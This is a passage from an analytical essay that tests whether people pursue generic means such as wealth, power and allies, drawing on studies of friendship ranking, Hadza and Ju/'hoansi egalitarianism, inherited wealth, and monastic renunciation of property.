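| Benefits received | .45 | .45 | .45 |
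| Frequency of contact | .16 | .24 | .40 |
| Popularity | .16 | .18 | .11 |

Perceived rank was also the strongest predictor in every sample when DeScioli and Kurzban controlled for all the other answers at once. Among the students, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived rank multiplied the odds of a higher place on the list by about 5.4. Its lead was much smaller in the park sample, at about 2.2 against 1.8 for benefits.

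Participants also divided 100 points among their ten friends according to how close they felt to each. The best friend received nearly a quarter of the points. When participants imagined that their friends would see the result, 61% of the students and about 40% of the other participants spread the points more evenly. This fits the idea that people conceal their rankings, though some may have wanted to avoid hurting anyone.

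These surveys are weaker evidence about quarrels than they seem. Participants only guessed how their friends ranked them, and someone who is very fond of a friend may assume the feeling is mutual. DeScioli and Kurzban concede that many of the guesses were probably wrong, and that they did not experimentally change what people believed about their rank. The results would also fit the banker's paradox, since Tooby and Cosmides expect people to prefer friends who consider them hard to replace. Nobody in the surveys had to take sides in a dispute, so the answers can't show whether people value loyal friends as allies against an opponent, as insurance against illness, or for the pleasure of being liked.

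A larger study used friends' actual rankings of each other instead of guesses. MySpace, a social network, let its users publish a ranked list of "Top Friends". In *Best Friends*, DeScioli, Kurzban and colleagues (2011) collected about 11 million personal profiles between October 2007 and February 2008 and compared each user's first and second choices. Among the roughly 880,000 users whose two top friends ranked them differently, 69% had put first the friend who ranked them higher, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The next best predictor that applied to all friendships was distance, and 56% had put first the friend who lived closer. When the study compared first and eighth choices, 89% had put first the friend who ranked them higher.

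The lists were public, however, and users often asked their friends for a higher place. Some may have put a friend first because that friend had already done the same for them, and researchers can't tell from a single snapshot of the network who did so first. The sample also left out private profiles and probably contained too many popular people.

Popularity itself hardly mattered to these choices, which counts against the idea that people prefer friends who are likely to be on the winning side. Liben-Nowell, Knipe and Coalson's *Indifferent Attachment* analysed the MySpace data further and also found that users were nearly indifferent to popularity when choosing between their top two friends. But in *The Dominance of Liking*, Chinese adolescents whom many classmates liked received more friendship nominations. Perhaps popularity helps a person gain friends but has little effect on which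 friend people rank first.

### Friends who do not keep accounts

The main objection to treating friendship as an exchange is that friends dislike keeping accounts. *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (Clark and Mills, 1979) distinguishes exchange relationships, in which people give a benefit because they have received one, from communal relationships, in which they give it because the other person needs it. In this research, repaying a favour made a person more attractive to someone who wanted an exchange relationship but less attractive to someone who wanted a communal one. So a man who insists on paying his friend for a lift to the hospital may offend her.

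Later experiments looked at whether friends keep track of who does what. In one, described in Xue's *Friendship and Social Relationships in a Tibetan Village* (2014), a participant took over a task that someone else had started with a coloured pen. Friends were more likely than strangers to pick up a pen of the same colour, which hid how much each person had done. DeScioli and Kurzban report another experiment, in which Clark, Mills and Corcoran counted how often people looked at a light that supposedly showed their partner's contributions to a joint task but never changed. Strangers checked it frequently and friends much less often.

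In her 2003 chapter "Cooperation without counting", the anthropologist Joan Silk reviewed evidence that friends avoid openly keeping count of what they do for each other. They can still notice what each contributes. In an experiment with students in the United States, China and Japan, Xue and Silk found that people kept track of their partner's contributions whether the partner was a friend or a stranger, but friends were less likely to stop cooperating when the contributions were unequal. Kurzban similarly notes in *Who is your best friend's best friend?* that people may be tracking costs and benefits even though they deny it.

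Research outside Western countries also suggests friends give according to need. The Human Generosity Project found that people in Fiji and among the Ik of Uganda help friends in trouble without expecting repayment, according to PsyPost's *Beyond transactions*. An article on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes a similar custom among the Maasai, who think it crude even to mention debt between such friends.

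However, people who give without expecting repayment may still care what their friends can do for them. Xue cites studies suggesting that practical help, including loans, matters more than emotional support to friendships in China, West Africa and Indonesia. People who value their friends for practical help fit the reason premise better than people who want only company, though someone can expect a loan from a friend without having befriended him to get one.

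### Useful without a plan

People can have useful friends without choosing them for their usefulness, even when selection favoured the motive behind the friendship because friends were useful. Tooby and Cosmides expect people to enjoy helping their friends without looking for anything in return, because being a good companion would have attracted loyal friends to our ancestors. In Brandeis University's *Social media study shows how we choose friends*, DeScioli likewise says that the way people rank their friends is "not conscious", and that people generally just feel closer to those who rank them highly.

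Friends can also benefit each other without keeping track of favours. Hammerstein argues in *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* that biologists have paid too little attention to animals' ability to switch partners. He compares this to buying petrol. Drivers often return to the same station but will switch if another is cheaper, which gives each station a reason to keep its prices down. Friends who do little for each other may likewise drift apart without either having counted the favours.

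Silk doubts that this removes the need to weigh a friendship's drawbacks. According to Xue, she thinks people would still do best to choose the friends who offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. Xue adds that partner-choice models do not easily explain why people sometimes keep old friends when better ones seem to be available. A planner who wanted friends only as a means would switch to the better ones, unless she valued the reliability that comes with a long history.

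DeScioli and Kurzban note that people also help friends who will probably never be able to repay them. Someone who looks after a dying friend gains little that would serve her other plans, except perhaps a good reputation among those who see her do it. Affection is the more natural explanation, whether it comes from an evolved drive or from years spent together.

Affection may even make friendship more useful than planning could. Someone who helps only while it serves her goals is a fair-weather friend, and Tooby and Cosmides expect people to watch for such friends. They also note that buying a friend's car feels awkward because people take explicit bargaining as a sign of a shallow relationship. Money is just as useful to someone who values it only for what it buys, but a person who values friends only for what they can do may have to hide this or end up with few friends. An agent that can't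 feel affection could have good reason to want allies and still be bad at making friends.

Some alliances, by contrast, are openly strategic. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, and three parties hold 45, 35 and 20 of them. The two smaller parties disagree about taxes and dislike each other, but together they have 55 seats, so they form a government. Each leader could say what the alliance is for. If an election then gave the larger of the two parties 51 seats, it would no longer need its partner and would probably govern alone. Here people seek allies because allies serve their goals, and lose interest when allies stop serving them, as the reason premise predicts.

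Male Tibetan macaques also form coalitions, with no sign of planning them. *Social Rank or Social Bonds* reports 65 cases of coalition behaviour among adult males, who were more likely to support males of high rank and males with whom they had close bonds. The monkeys need only be drawn to certain companions to behave this way, though a politician seeking strong and loyal allies would make similar choices. *Extent and limits of cooperation in animals* (Cheney, 2011) reports that individuals in many species are strongly motivated to form close social bonds, so the human wish for friends may well be older than human planning.

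The reason premise therefore holds for the party leaders but is doubtful for most friends. Many friendships may also change from one type to the other. The anthropologist Daniel Hruschka, whose model Xue quotes, suggests that friends begin with small, calculated favours and move on to larger ones if the other person's conduct justifies it. Eventually they stop calculating and help simply because the person is a friend. Someone at this last stage would resemble the surgeon who first saved for a house and later saved for pleasure. Any practical reasons that person once had for the friendship would no longer explain why they sit by their friend's hospital bed.

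## Foraging societies that prevent accumulation

Some hunter-gatherer societies own so little that their members rely mainly on one another to get through a bad month. They share meat instead of storing it, mock people who boast, and have no chiefs who can give orders. The pattern premise, that people in very different societies seek the same generic means, looks weakest here. Bain and Bongiorno's findings seem to challenge it less, because even the participants who said a limited sum would be enough wanted more money than most people will ever have.

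### Immediate and delayed returns

The anthropologist James Woodburn studied the Hadza of northern Tanzania. *Status does not predict stress* reports that there are about 1,000 Hadza, of whom about 250 live mostly on wild food. Their camps average 30 adults and move about every six weeks. Woodburn grouped the Hadza with the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, whom older books call the !Kung.

*James Woodburn (1934–2022)*, an obituary published by the ASA, an association of social anthropologists, describes "Egalitarian societies" (1982) as his most influential paper. It contrasts two kinds of economy. In an immediate-return society, people eat what they find within hours or days and use tools that are easy to make and carry. In a delayed-return society, people put work into things that benefit them later, such as boats, fish traps or stored food, and hold rights over these things in the meantime.

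People in immediate-return societies do not depend on particular others for food and can choose where to live, so it is hard to gain power by withholding what others need. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*, Woodburn wrote that these societies also "systematically eliminate distinctions" of wealth, power and status, except those between men and women. They would not need to keep doing this if nobody ever tried to get ahead.

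### How people stop one another from getting ahead

Much of the sharing happens because people ask for food, often loudly. The anthropologist Nicolas Peterson called this demand sharing in a 1993 article. Giving when asked makes sense even for a hunter who would prefer to keep his meat. Suppose Baraka has four portions, each worth less to his family than the one before, and the fourth, which will soon spoil, is worth only 1. A hungry neighbour asks for one, and refusing would start a quarrel that Baraka counts as a loss of 2. He should give her the fourth portion, because the quarrel would be the bigger loss. If he could dry it and eat it next week, when it might be worth 6, he would do better to refuse.

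People also belittle success. A Ju/'hoansi man told the anthropologist Richard Lee, who published the explanation in 1969, that pride might one day lead a boastful hunter to kill somebody. "So we always speak of his meat as worthless," he said, as quoted in *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022). On this account, people insult the meat deliberately to keep themselves safe. However, this is one man's explanation to a visitor, and he may have thought of it afterwards as a justification.

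Gambling can scatter possessions, and anthropologists have described its levelling effect among some peoples who grow gardens. It levels wealth only if the winners have to keep playing, so that nobody keeps their winnings for long. Without that condition, a fair game among ten men with five arrows each would soon leave some with more than the rest. Gambling also weakens the link between making arrows and having them, which gives a skilled man less reason to make more than he needs.

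Moving limits both wealth and power. A family that walks to a new camp every six weeks owns only what it can carry. Hadza people often leave one camp for another, so if a man starts giving orders, the others may all leave.

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) surveyed 48 societies, ranging from small bands to settled chiefdoms, to find out how followers control their leaders. He concluded that members of egalitarian societies deliberately keep them egalitarian. They criticize or ridicule a bossy leader, then disobey or shun him, and as a last resort kill him.

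The P2P Foundation wiki's extracts from Boehm's article describe the killings. Hadza who want to retaliate can kill by stealth, at little risk to themselves, and a !Kung community may execute "extremely aggressive men". The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed people they considered sorcerers, because the anthropologist who studied them did not think they were consciously singling out aggressive people.

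Boehm disputed the view that equality follows from circumstances, such as a wandering band's inability to accumulate goods, regardless of what anyone intends. He replied that equality is also found among settled gardeners and herders, so no single circumstance can explain it. Kristen Hawkes, who also studies the Hadza, agrees that a lack of possessions is not enough to produce equality. In *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, she points out that males form dominance hierarchies in all the great apes, which own nothing. But she disputes the view that equality shows a distinctly human capacity for cooperation.

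### Keeping leaders down takes power

Boehm called the arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the rest of the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate them. Course notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville sum up the principle behind it as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated."

Someone who would love to rule can still have good reason to support this arrangement. Suppose a camp has 20 adults, each equally likely to end up in charge if someone does. Ruling is worth 100, and being ruled is worth −10. Each adult's expected result is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10, or −4.5, so all of them should prefer a camp without a ruler. A man strong enough to have a one-in-five chance of ruling can expect to gain 12, so he should want a contest for power, and the others have reason to watch him closely.

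These numbers are invented, but they show that people without chiefs may still want power. Members of a camp that can overrule its strongest man have a good deal of power together, and they use it to keep control of their own lives. In terms of the laboratory experiments, they give up a chance at power over others to protect control over their own affairs. This supports the pattern premise for control and for allies, and weakens it only for command.

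Their restraint depends on the group being stronger than any one member. Boehm saw a "potentially explosive political tension" in such a system, according to another extract, P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*. So the peaceful equality of a Hadza camp is poor evidence of what a person would do if the others could neither kill him nor leave.

### Three explanations for owning little

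People may own little because they want no more than they use, because others stop them from keeping more, or because they keep their wealth in forms that a visitor would not count, such as skill and friends in distant places. These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | When people can take more in private | When goods become easy to store and guard | When a family has few partners |
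|---|---|---|---|
| They want no more than they use | They leave it | They go on owning little | It does not feel deprived |
| Others stop them | They take it | They begin to accumulate | It may even have more left, because fewer people ask for a share |
| They store wealth in skills and partners | They take it, then give much of it to partners | They rely more on goods and less on partners | It suffers more in a bad year |

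The explanations can all be partly true. The same woman might want few pots because they are heavy, hide some honey from her neighbours, and give away beads to keep a friend.

Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, ran an experiment to find out whether food-sharing among the Hadza comes from an inner wish for fairness. According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, 117 adults from 11 camps took part in 2019. Each received tokens representing food, sometimes more and sometimes fewer than another member of the community, and could then give some away or take more without other people knowing what they chose.

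Of the Hadza who started with more than the other person, 40.9% gave some away and 30% took even more. Many of those who started with less took more than an equal split required. Across all the tasks, the most common choice was to take everything. This is good evidence against the idea that the Hadza share because they want no more than they use, at least for food. It is weaker evidence about goods, since someone who takes all the food may be hungry or have children to feed, and tokens from a researcher differ from a kill that neighbours saw brought into camp.

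The results resembled real sharing only when participants could take from others. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that demands from others, or fairness rules that people feel obliged to follow, could be enough to keep food circulating. Earlier research also suggests that sharing depends on a person's surroundings. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that Hadza who changed camps contributed about as much in a sharing game as others in their new camp. People whose generosity was fixed would not have adjusted like this, although some may have moved to camps whose habits already suited them.

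Hadza with more exposure to other cultures were more willing to accept having less than someone else. If contact with markets causes this, outside influence may weaken the demands that keep people equal. But a single set of experiments cannot rule out that people who mind inequality less are more likely to seek such contact.

### Keeping wealth in other people

Foragers who cannot store food can still prepare for hunger by sharing when they have plenty and receiving when they run short. Bird, Smith and Kushnick (2002) tested this idea among the Meriam, an island people in Australia's Torres Strait who fish, collect shellfish and hunt turtles. They found that the larger a harvest was, the more likely a family was to share part of it outside the household. We would expect this if people shared as a way of saving, but also if neighbours asked for more when there was more to ask for, so the finding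 does little to separate the two explanations.

Clearer evidence of planning comes from hxaro, a Ju/'hoansi custom described by the anthropologist Polly Wiessner. Two partners, who may live far apart, exchange gifts such as beads, with a long delay before the return gift. When food or water runs short at home, one partner can stay with the other. In a drought, a family that has given away ten necklaces may therefore have several places to go, which would help it more than keeping the necklaces.

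Partners in different places protect each other better than close neighbours would. Suppose when a family's own area is dry, each partner's area is also dry half the time, independently of the others. A family with one partner then has nowhere to go in half of its dry years, while a family with three partners has nowhere to go in one dry year in eight.

Hxaro fits awkwardly with Woodburn's "immediate-return" label, because a gift that brings help years later is a delayed return. The Ju/'hoansi save by building friendships, though they may also enjoy the gifts and visits for their own sake. The custom is better evidence that allies are useful than that each giver is planning for a drought.

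### What parents pass on

*Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues, 2009) compiles 43 measures of three kinds of wealth from 21 populations, including the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi. Material wealth meant land, livestock and household goods. Embodied wealth meant strength, body weight, skill and surviving children. Relational wealth meant ties to people who share food or give other help.

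For each population, they asked the researcher who had studied it how much a 1% difference in each kind of wealth would affect a household's well-being, and turned the answers into weights that add up to 1. They also estimated how strongly parents' wealth predicts their children's. An estimate of 0 means it predicts nothing, and one close to 1 means children of rich parents stay almost as far ahead as their parents were. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to about 1, when one household has everything.

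| Economy | Weight of embodied wealth | Weight of relational wealth | Weight of material wealth | Inheritance | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Gardeners without ploughs | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Farmers | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The weights support the view that foragers' wealth is mostly in their bodies and relationships. But anthropologists chose the weights by judgement, already knowing what foragers are thought to rely on. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues checked the weight of material wealth against statistics from other herding, farming and gardening societies and got similar results, but they had no such statistics for foragers.

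Inheritance matters because luck accumulates when parents can pass it on. In their model, the long-run variance of wealth (measured in logarithms) is:

long-run variance = variance caused by luck in one generation ÷ (1 − inheritance²)

Inheritance of material wealth averaged 0.13 among foragers and gardeners, which raises the variance in wealth caused by luck by less than 2%. Among herders and farmers it averaged 0.61, which raises that variance by about 59%. A herder can leave the animals he gains in a good year to his son, whereas the extra food a Hadza hunter brings home is soon eaten.

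Skills and partners are harder to hand down. Hadza parents' success in finding food hardly predicted their children's (0.05). Among the Ju/'hoansi, parents' number of exchange partners predicted their children's somewhat better (0.21), but this figure comes from only 26 parent-child pairs, so the true one could be close to zero. Foragers still start out unequal. In foraging and gardening societies together, a child of the richest tenth was more than three times as likely to end up in the richest tenth as a child of the poorest tenth. The ratio was about 11 among farmers and above 20 among herders.

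Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues attribute 45% of the difference in inheritance between herders and farmers on one side and foragers and gardeners on the other to technology, mainly because herders and farmers depend more on material wealth. They attribute the other 55% to institutions, mainly because foragers and gardeners pass on less of the material wealth they have. That would fit Boehm's view that people level wealth deliberately. But the 55% is what remains after accounting for how much each society depends on each kind of wealth, and some of it may reflect the goods themselves, since cattle breed and cooking pots wear out.

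The forager figures for material wealth also come from a single community, the fishers of Lamalera in Indonesia, who live in one place, trade and do some farming. These figures provide no evidence about the possessions of the Hadza or the Ju/'hoansi. A Gini coefficient measures how unequally wealth is distributed, not how much people own or want. If every family in a village hoarded the same amount of grain, the Gini coefficient for grain would be 0.

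The study's best evidence about storage comes from an exception. Some foragers depend on rich fishing sites that a family can defend and leave to its children, and these foragers have substantial differences in wealth. Like the Hadza, they live on wild food, so foraging alone does not keep people equal. Having something worth guarding seems to matter more.

### What "egalitarian" means

*Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) reviewed societies that anthropologists call egalitarian and found that people in them were often unequal in physical ability, social ties, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, material wealth or land, and number of children. Even among the Hadza, men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives, according to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*.

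Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden instead propose calling a society egalitarian if circumstances let most people secure their own status, autonomy and access to resources. On this view, a society can be relatively equal without its members valuing equality. People ask for a share because they want meat, mock a braggart because they don't want to rank below him, and leave a camp because they don't want to take orders. If that is right, the Hadza are much better evidence for the pattern premise than they first appeared, since resources, respect and freedom of action are among the means people would seek if the thesis is true.

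Meliou and Ramoglou (2026) agree with this account of people's motives in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a reply accepted by the same journal, but object that favourable circumstances do not help everyone equally. A woman with small children or few relatives may be unable to leave a camp where someone treats her badly, and an older man's opinion may carry more weight in a discussion that is open to all. They offer no new measurements, but their point affects how to interpret the lack of accumulation. Some people may own little or stay quiet because they lack the standing to demand more, and an observer could mistake this for contentment.

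The new definition also makes it easier to interpret almost any behaviour as self-interested. Hoarding can be read as securing resources, and giving everything away as earning status or future help. If both count as pursuing generic means, neither is evidence that people pursue them.

### Telling a prediction from an excuse

The same danger applies to the thesis itself. A supporter can say that people will accumulate goods that last and that they can defend, and otherwise invest in skills and partners. A planner would do the same, since food that will rot or be taken by neighbours is not worth gathering. On that reading, the usefulness claim never implied that a Hadza hunter should store a lot of food. But if a supporter adds these conditions only after finding people who don't store food, those people no longer provide a test of the thesis.

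It becomes a test if the supporter says in advance which kinds of wealth should matter and where. The defended fishing sites come close, because Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues' model predicts inequality wherever parents can pass on an important form of wealth, as they can with these sites. But some farming and herding societies have little inequality even though families there have wealth to pass on. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues suggest that people in these societies level wealth deliberately, and mention cattle herders in Madagascar who redistribute rich families' wealth at lavish funeral feasts. So people who can accumulate wealth do not always keep doing so, and a supporter would have to explain who gains what from the feasts before citing them in favour of the thesis.

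Studies that follow the same people through a change would be more informative than comparisons between societies. Researchers could give some Hadza camps lockable boxes or a way to preserve meat, and compare them with similar camps that received neither. People who plan ahead should then store more and perhaps give less away, while people who want no more than they use should leave the boxes nearly empty. If neighbours are what stops people from storing things, people should store more in boxes that others cannot see or open than in boxes in plain view. Researchers would have to record people's goals beforehand, because an empty box is weak evidence against the thesis if storing things would not have helped anyone's plans.

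The claim that people save through partners can also be tested. If it is true, Ju/'hoansi whose own area has more uncertain rainfall should keep more hxaro partners, and should choose them in places whose droughts do not coincide with their own. People with more partners should also get through droughts more easily, whether they then want to hunt, trade or raise children. If partners made no difference in bad years, and people with safe stores and definite plans still chose not to use those stores, the forager evidence would count against the pursuit claim.

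## People who renounce wealth and power

Monks, nuns and hermits mostly go without wealth and power by choice, unlike the Hadza hunter whose neighbours demand his meat. Many could have had money or influence but refused it, and can explain why. That makes them the clearest human counterexamples to the pursuit claim, though how much they count against it depends on what they were trying to achieve.

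### Goals that give no reason to gather means

Some final goals directly rule out owning things. If a man's goal is to own nothing, a gift of money moves him further from that goal, even if he could spend the money well.

Other goals are about being a certain sort of person. Bostrom allows for such goals, and gives the example of an agent that wants to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. Similarly, a professor who wants to become humble might refuse to chair her department because she expects to enjoy the deference. Her goal isn't about rank itself, so someone with the same goal who could run the department without growing vain would not have this reason to refuse.

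A goal can also require few resources. A retired sailor who wants to read the *Odyssey* once in Greek needs a grammar, a dictionary and a few years, and a fortune would help very little. Other goals have a short horizon, and a man who cares only about dancing at tonight's wedding gains nothing by opening a savings account. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent might not develop technology if it cared much less about the future than about the present.

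These kinds of goals differ from goals that simply don't require wealth. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem needs only pencil and paper, but money would buy her a quiet room and free her from teaching. She turns down a better-paid job because it would take up more time than the salary could buy back. She might live as plainly as the man who wants to own nothing, but an observer could tell them apart by offering each a gift of money, which only she would accept.

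Even people who renounce one generic means usually want others. A monk may own nothing but still want good health, a learned teacher and loyal companions.

### The Jain vow of non-possession

Jainism, an Indian religion more than two thousand years old, asks its monks and nuns to take five great vows. Jacobi's *Jaina Sutras 01 Acharang Sutra and Kalpa Sutra* translates the beginning of the fifth as "I renounce all attachments, whether little or much, small or great, living or lifeless". The monk also promises not to cause others to form such attachments or consent to their doing so. This seems to rule out getting round the vow by having a friend hold property for him.

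According to the Pluralism Project's entry on *aparigraha*, the Jain term for non-possession, Jains think that clinging to things or people leads to greed, jealousy, selfishness and violence, and so binds the soul to the cycle of birth and death. On this view property is an obstacle to liberation, so a monk who refuses it is planning well. He reasons from ends to means, as the reason premise requires, but his reasoning leads him to give up wealth.

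It is less clear whether the vow concerns objects or attitudes. One of the main Jain texts defines possession as a kind of infatuation, which would make the vow a goal to be a certain sort of person. Yet Jains also argue about particular objects. Jainpedia reports that the sects dress differently because they disagree over the vow. Digambara monks go naked because they hold that a mendicant must renounce clothes too, while mendicants of the other main sect wear white robes. Digambara nuns also wear robes, so the sect does not regard them as the equals of its monks.

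Even a naked Jain monk carries a water pot and a broom for brushing small creatures out of his way. These serve his other vows and his health, so he needs a few things even though his goal forbids possessions. Lay Jains take a milder vow to limit what they own. A householder who sets a limit on his wealth and earns until he reaches it has a goal that can be satisfied, and he fits the pursuit claim until then.

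### Buddhist monks and money

Dhamma.gift's *Rūpiyasikkhāpada* gives the story behind the Buddhist rule on gold and silver, in Pali and English. A family used to set food aside for a monk named Upananda. One morning their son cried for meat, so they gave him the monk's portion and offered to buy Upananda something else with a coin. Upananda asked for the coin instead. The father handed it over but complained that the monks accepted money just as ordinary people did. The Buddha rebuked Upananda, partly because such conduct would affect people's confidence in the monks. He made it an offence for a monk to take gold, silver or money, have someone else take it, or consent to its being deposited for him.

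Upananda could have accepted the meat, but not the coin that could have bought the meat or anything else. The rule covers copper, wooden and resin coins and whatever else people use in commerce, so it targets the property that makes money useful for many different ends. *Vinaya Pitaka (1)* (Horner, 2014) includes a companion rule, made after some monks traded with gold and silver and lay people complained in that case too.

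A monk who breaks the rule has to give up the money in front of the community and confess. *Nissaggiya Pācittiya*, a commentary on this class of rules, explains that forfeiture is symbolic in most cases but real when it involves money. The monks ask a monastery worker or lay follower to look into the matter, and if he offers to buy something, they may mention ghee, oil, honey or syrup. Everyone except the monk who took the money may then share these. If the layman won't buy anything or throw the money away, the community appoints a "money discarder", who must be free of bias and fear, and who commits an offence himself if he takes note of where he throws it.

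This last detail suggests that whoever wrote the rule did not entirely trust the monks. It resembles the locked savings account that Rosa chose, because a coin is a greater danger than a bowl of rice to a monk who wants to be free of craving.

The concern about public confidence points to another reason. Monks lived on what lay people gave them, so a reputation for refusing money helped to keep them fed. By refusing it, they gave up one generic means and protected another, the goodwill of their supporters. The story doesn't show which reason mattered more, and a monk could well have had both.

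### Using without owning

The followers of Francis of Assisi tried to go further by owning nothing even as a group. Their rule, which the Pope approved in 1223, forbade them to accept coins, directly or through someone else, or to take possession of any house or place. But the order grew quickly, and thousands of friars needed somewhere to sleep, preach and study. In 1230 Pope Gregory IX allowed trusted friends of the order to hold money for the friars, and in 1245 Innocent IV made the papacy the owner of the property the friars used. Nicholas III confirmed this arrangement in his 1279 bull *Exiit qui seminat*, under which the friars could use things but had no right to own them, individually or in common. He held that Christ had taught this way of life by example.

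A friar in a convent that belonged to the Pope had shelter, a library and food, but he had no right to sell the building, sue anyone who damaged it, or leave it to an heir. The friars had regained most of what makes property useful for living and preaching, and had mainly given up the ability to exchange it.

John XXII attacked the arrangement. In March 1322 he lifted Nicholas's ban on debating the question, and in December, in *Ad conditorem canonum*, he gave up the papacy's ownership of most goods given to the friars from then on. He argued that use cannot be separated from ownership when the use destroys the thing. If a friar eats a piece of cheese, it makes no sense to say that the Pope still owns it. John also argued that renouncing property makes people better only if it makes them less anxious about worldly goods, and that the friars were no less anxious than other religious orders.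 In November 1323, in *Cum inter nonnullos*, he declared it heretical to go on asserting that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing, either individually or together. Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, resisted, fled the papal court in 1328 and was excommunicated.

John opposed the friars for political and legal reasons, so his remark about their anxiety is weak evidence of how they felt. His test is still a good one, because a renouncer who worries as much about his supplies as a merchant does still wants the means and has only given up the title to them. The friars who defied him are better evidence of sincerity, because they lost their positions, and some of them their safety, for a form of poverty that brought them no material benefit.

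### Monasteries that grew rich

Most religious orders let the community own what its members could not, and many communities became wealthy. In a 1994 article, the historian Gregory Schopen studied the monastic code of the Mūlasarvāstivādins, an Indian Buddhist school whose monks were forbidden to handle gold and silver. He found instructions for lending donated funds at interest, with security and a written contract, to support the monastery.

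The German sociologist Max Weber thought it paradoxical that disciplined asceticism kept creating the wealth that ascetics rejected. This can happen without anybody becoming greedy. If, for example, 40 monks each produce 10 units of wealth a year and live on 7, their house has 120 left over, enough to buy two fields at 60 each. Because monks leave no heirs, nobody divides the land when they die, and lay people's gifts add to the estate. Reformers regularly left such houses to start again in poverty. The Cistercians did so around 1100, and within about two centuries their English abbeys were among the country's major wool producers.

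The vows concerned what each member owned, but the community still needed land and income for ordinary goals such as repairing the roof, feeding the sick, teaching novices and lasting another hundred years. The effect of a goal that forbids possession also depends on whom it covers. A hermit who wants to own nothing himself can go and live in the forest, but an abbot who wants as many people as possible to live in poverty needs buildings, books and patrons.

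Records of monastic wealth don't show whether monasteries acquired it only to meet their communities' needs. Monks may also have liked comfort, as their critics alleged. If need were the only reason, a monastery should have stopped acquiring land once it was secure, unless it kept finding new work to do.

Better evidence that groups need property comes from modern communes. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 North American communes, religious and secular, from 1995 to 2000, by which time 85 had disbanded. Of those that owned all their land, 90.1% survived, compared with 81.8% of the others. Among the 233 with complete data, communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving, after allowing for size, age and other features. Perhaps financially healthy communes are more likely both to buy land and to last.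 But one commune in the study disbanded when the land it lived on was sold, a danger that ownership prevents.

### Renunciation as a strategy

Renunciation can also benefit the people who practise it. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, treats religion as a club good, which members produce together and enjoy more when the others take part fully. Such groups attract free riders, who enjoy the singing and the help in illness but contribute little. Iannaccone argues that strange and apparently wasteful demands, such as distinctive clothing or giving up ordinary pleasures, can leave rational members better off by keeping free riders away.

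Suppose a committed person values membership at 10 when everyone is committed but at 5 when half the members are free riders, and a free rider values it at 2 in either case. If anyone may join, the committed members get 5. If the group requires everyone to shave their heads and give up wine, which each person counts as a loss of 3, free riders would end up with −1. They stay away, and the committed members get 7. The committed members should therefore vote for the sacrifice, even though it produces nothing by itself.

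Iannaccone and his colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory, according to an article on the Oxford University Press blog (2013). Participants divided money between themselves and their group, which multiplied whatever they gave. They could also choose among groups that differed in how much of the money they kept would be lost. In a costly group, each dollar a person kept was worth only 55 cents. Larger contributions in such a group would not by themselves show that the sacrifice had kept free riders out, since anyone has more reason to give money away when keeping it is worth less. Iannaccone's theory also allows for this effect. For example, a monk who has given up wine has less reason to spend his evenings at an inn.

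The evidence from real communities is mixed. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compares the constraints and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but secular ones did not. If sacrifice worked only by deterring free riders, it should have helped both. Something about the religious setting, perhaps members' belief that the demands were sacred, seems to matter too.

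Religious communes have usually outlasted secular ones. Bader and colleagues cite a study of 143 American communes from 1776 to 1900, in which 63% of the religious communes but only 17% of the secular ones survived for ten years. One explanation they discuss is that people who expect their reward after death are less likely to leave when life in the commune disappoints them. In their own data the advantage was smaller, 86.0% against 77.6%, and was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for other features. Charging a fee to join or requiring members to share their income also made no significant difference.

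Bader and colleagues' conclusion that religion has no simple, direct effect on commune survival is too strong. They still estimate that religious communes' odds of surviving were about one and a half times those of other communes, which may be a real effect that 233 cases are too few to detect. They also controlled for each commune's age, which would have hidden part of religion's effect if religion had helped the older communes last until 1995. Their sample, drawn from a directory that communes chose to join, left out traditional monasteries, where members give up the most.

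### Sincere ascetics

Iannaccone's analysis seems to misdescribe many ascetics because it doesn't assume any special motive for religious activity. A woman who gives away her inheritance because she thinks attachment binds the soul isn't trying to keep free riders out of her convent. A hermit has no group to protect. The friars who followed Michael of Cesena into exile gave up their order's support for the sake of a doctrine about poverty.

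Iannaccone could reply that he was explaining why demanding groups succeed, not what motivates a nun. A vow can be useful to a convent even if the nun didn't take it for that reason, just as Marta's friendship with Paul was useful although she didn't choose it for its usefulness. If sacrifice keeps out people who aren't committed, the ones who remain should mostly be sincere. Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves, gives sincerity a larger role. He argues that onlookers are more likely to adopt a belief when they see its holders do things that would make no sense unless they really believed it, so real renunciation helps a faith to spread.

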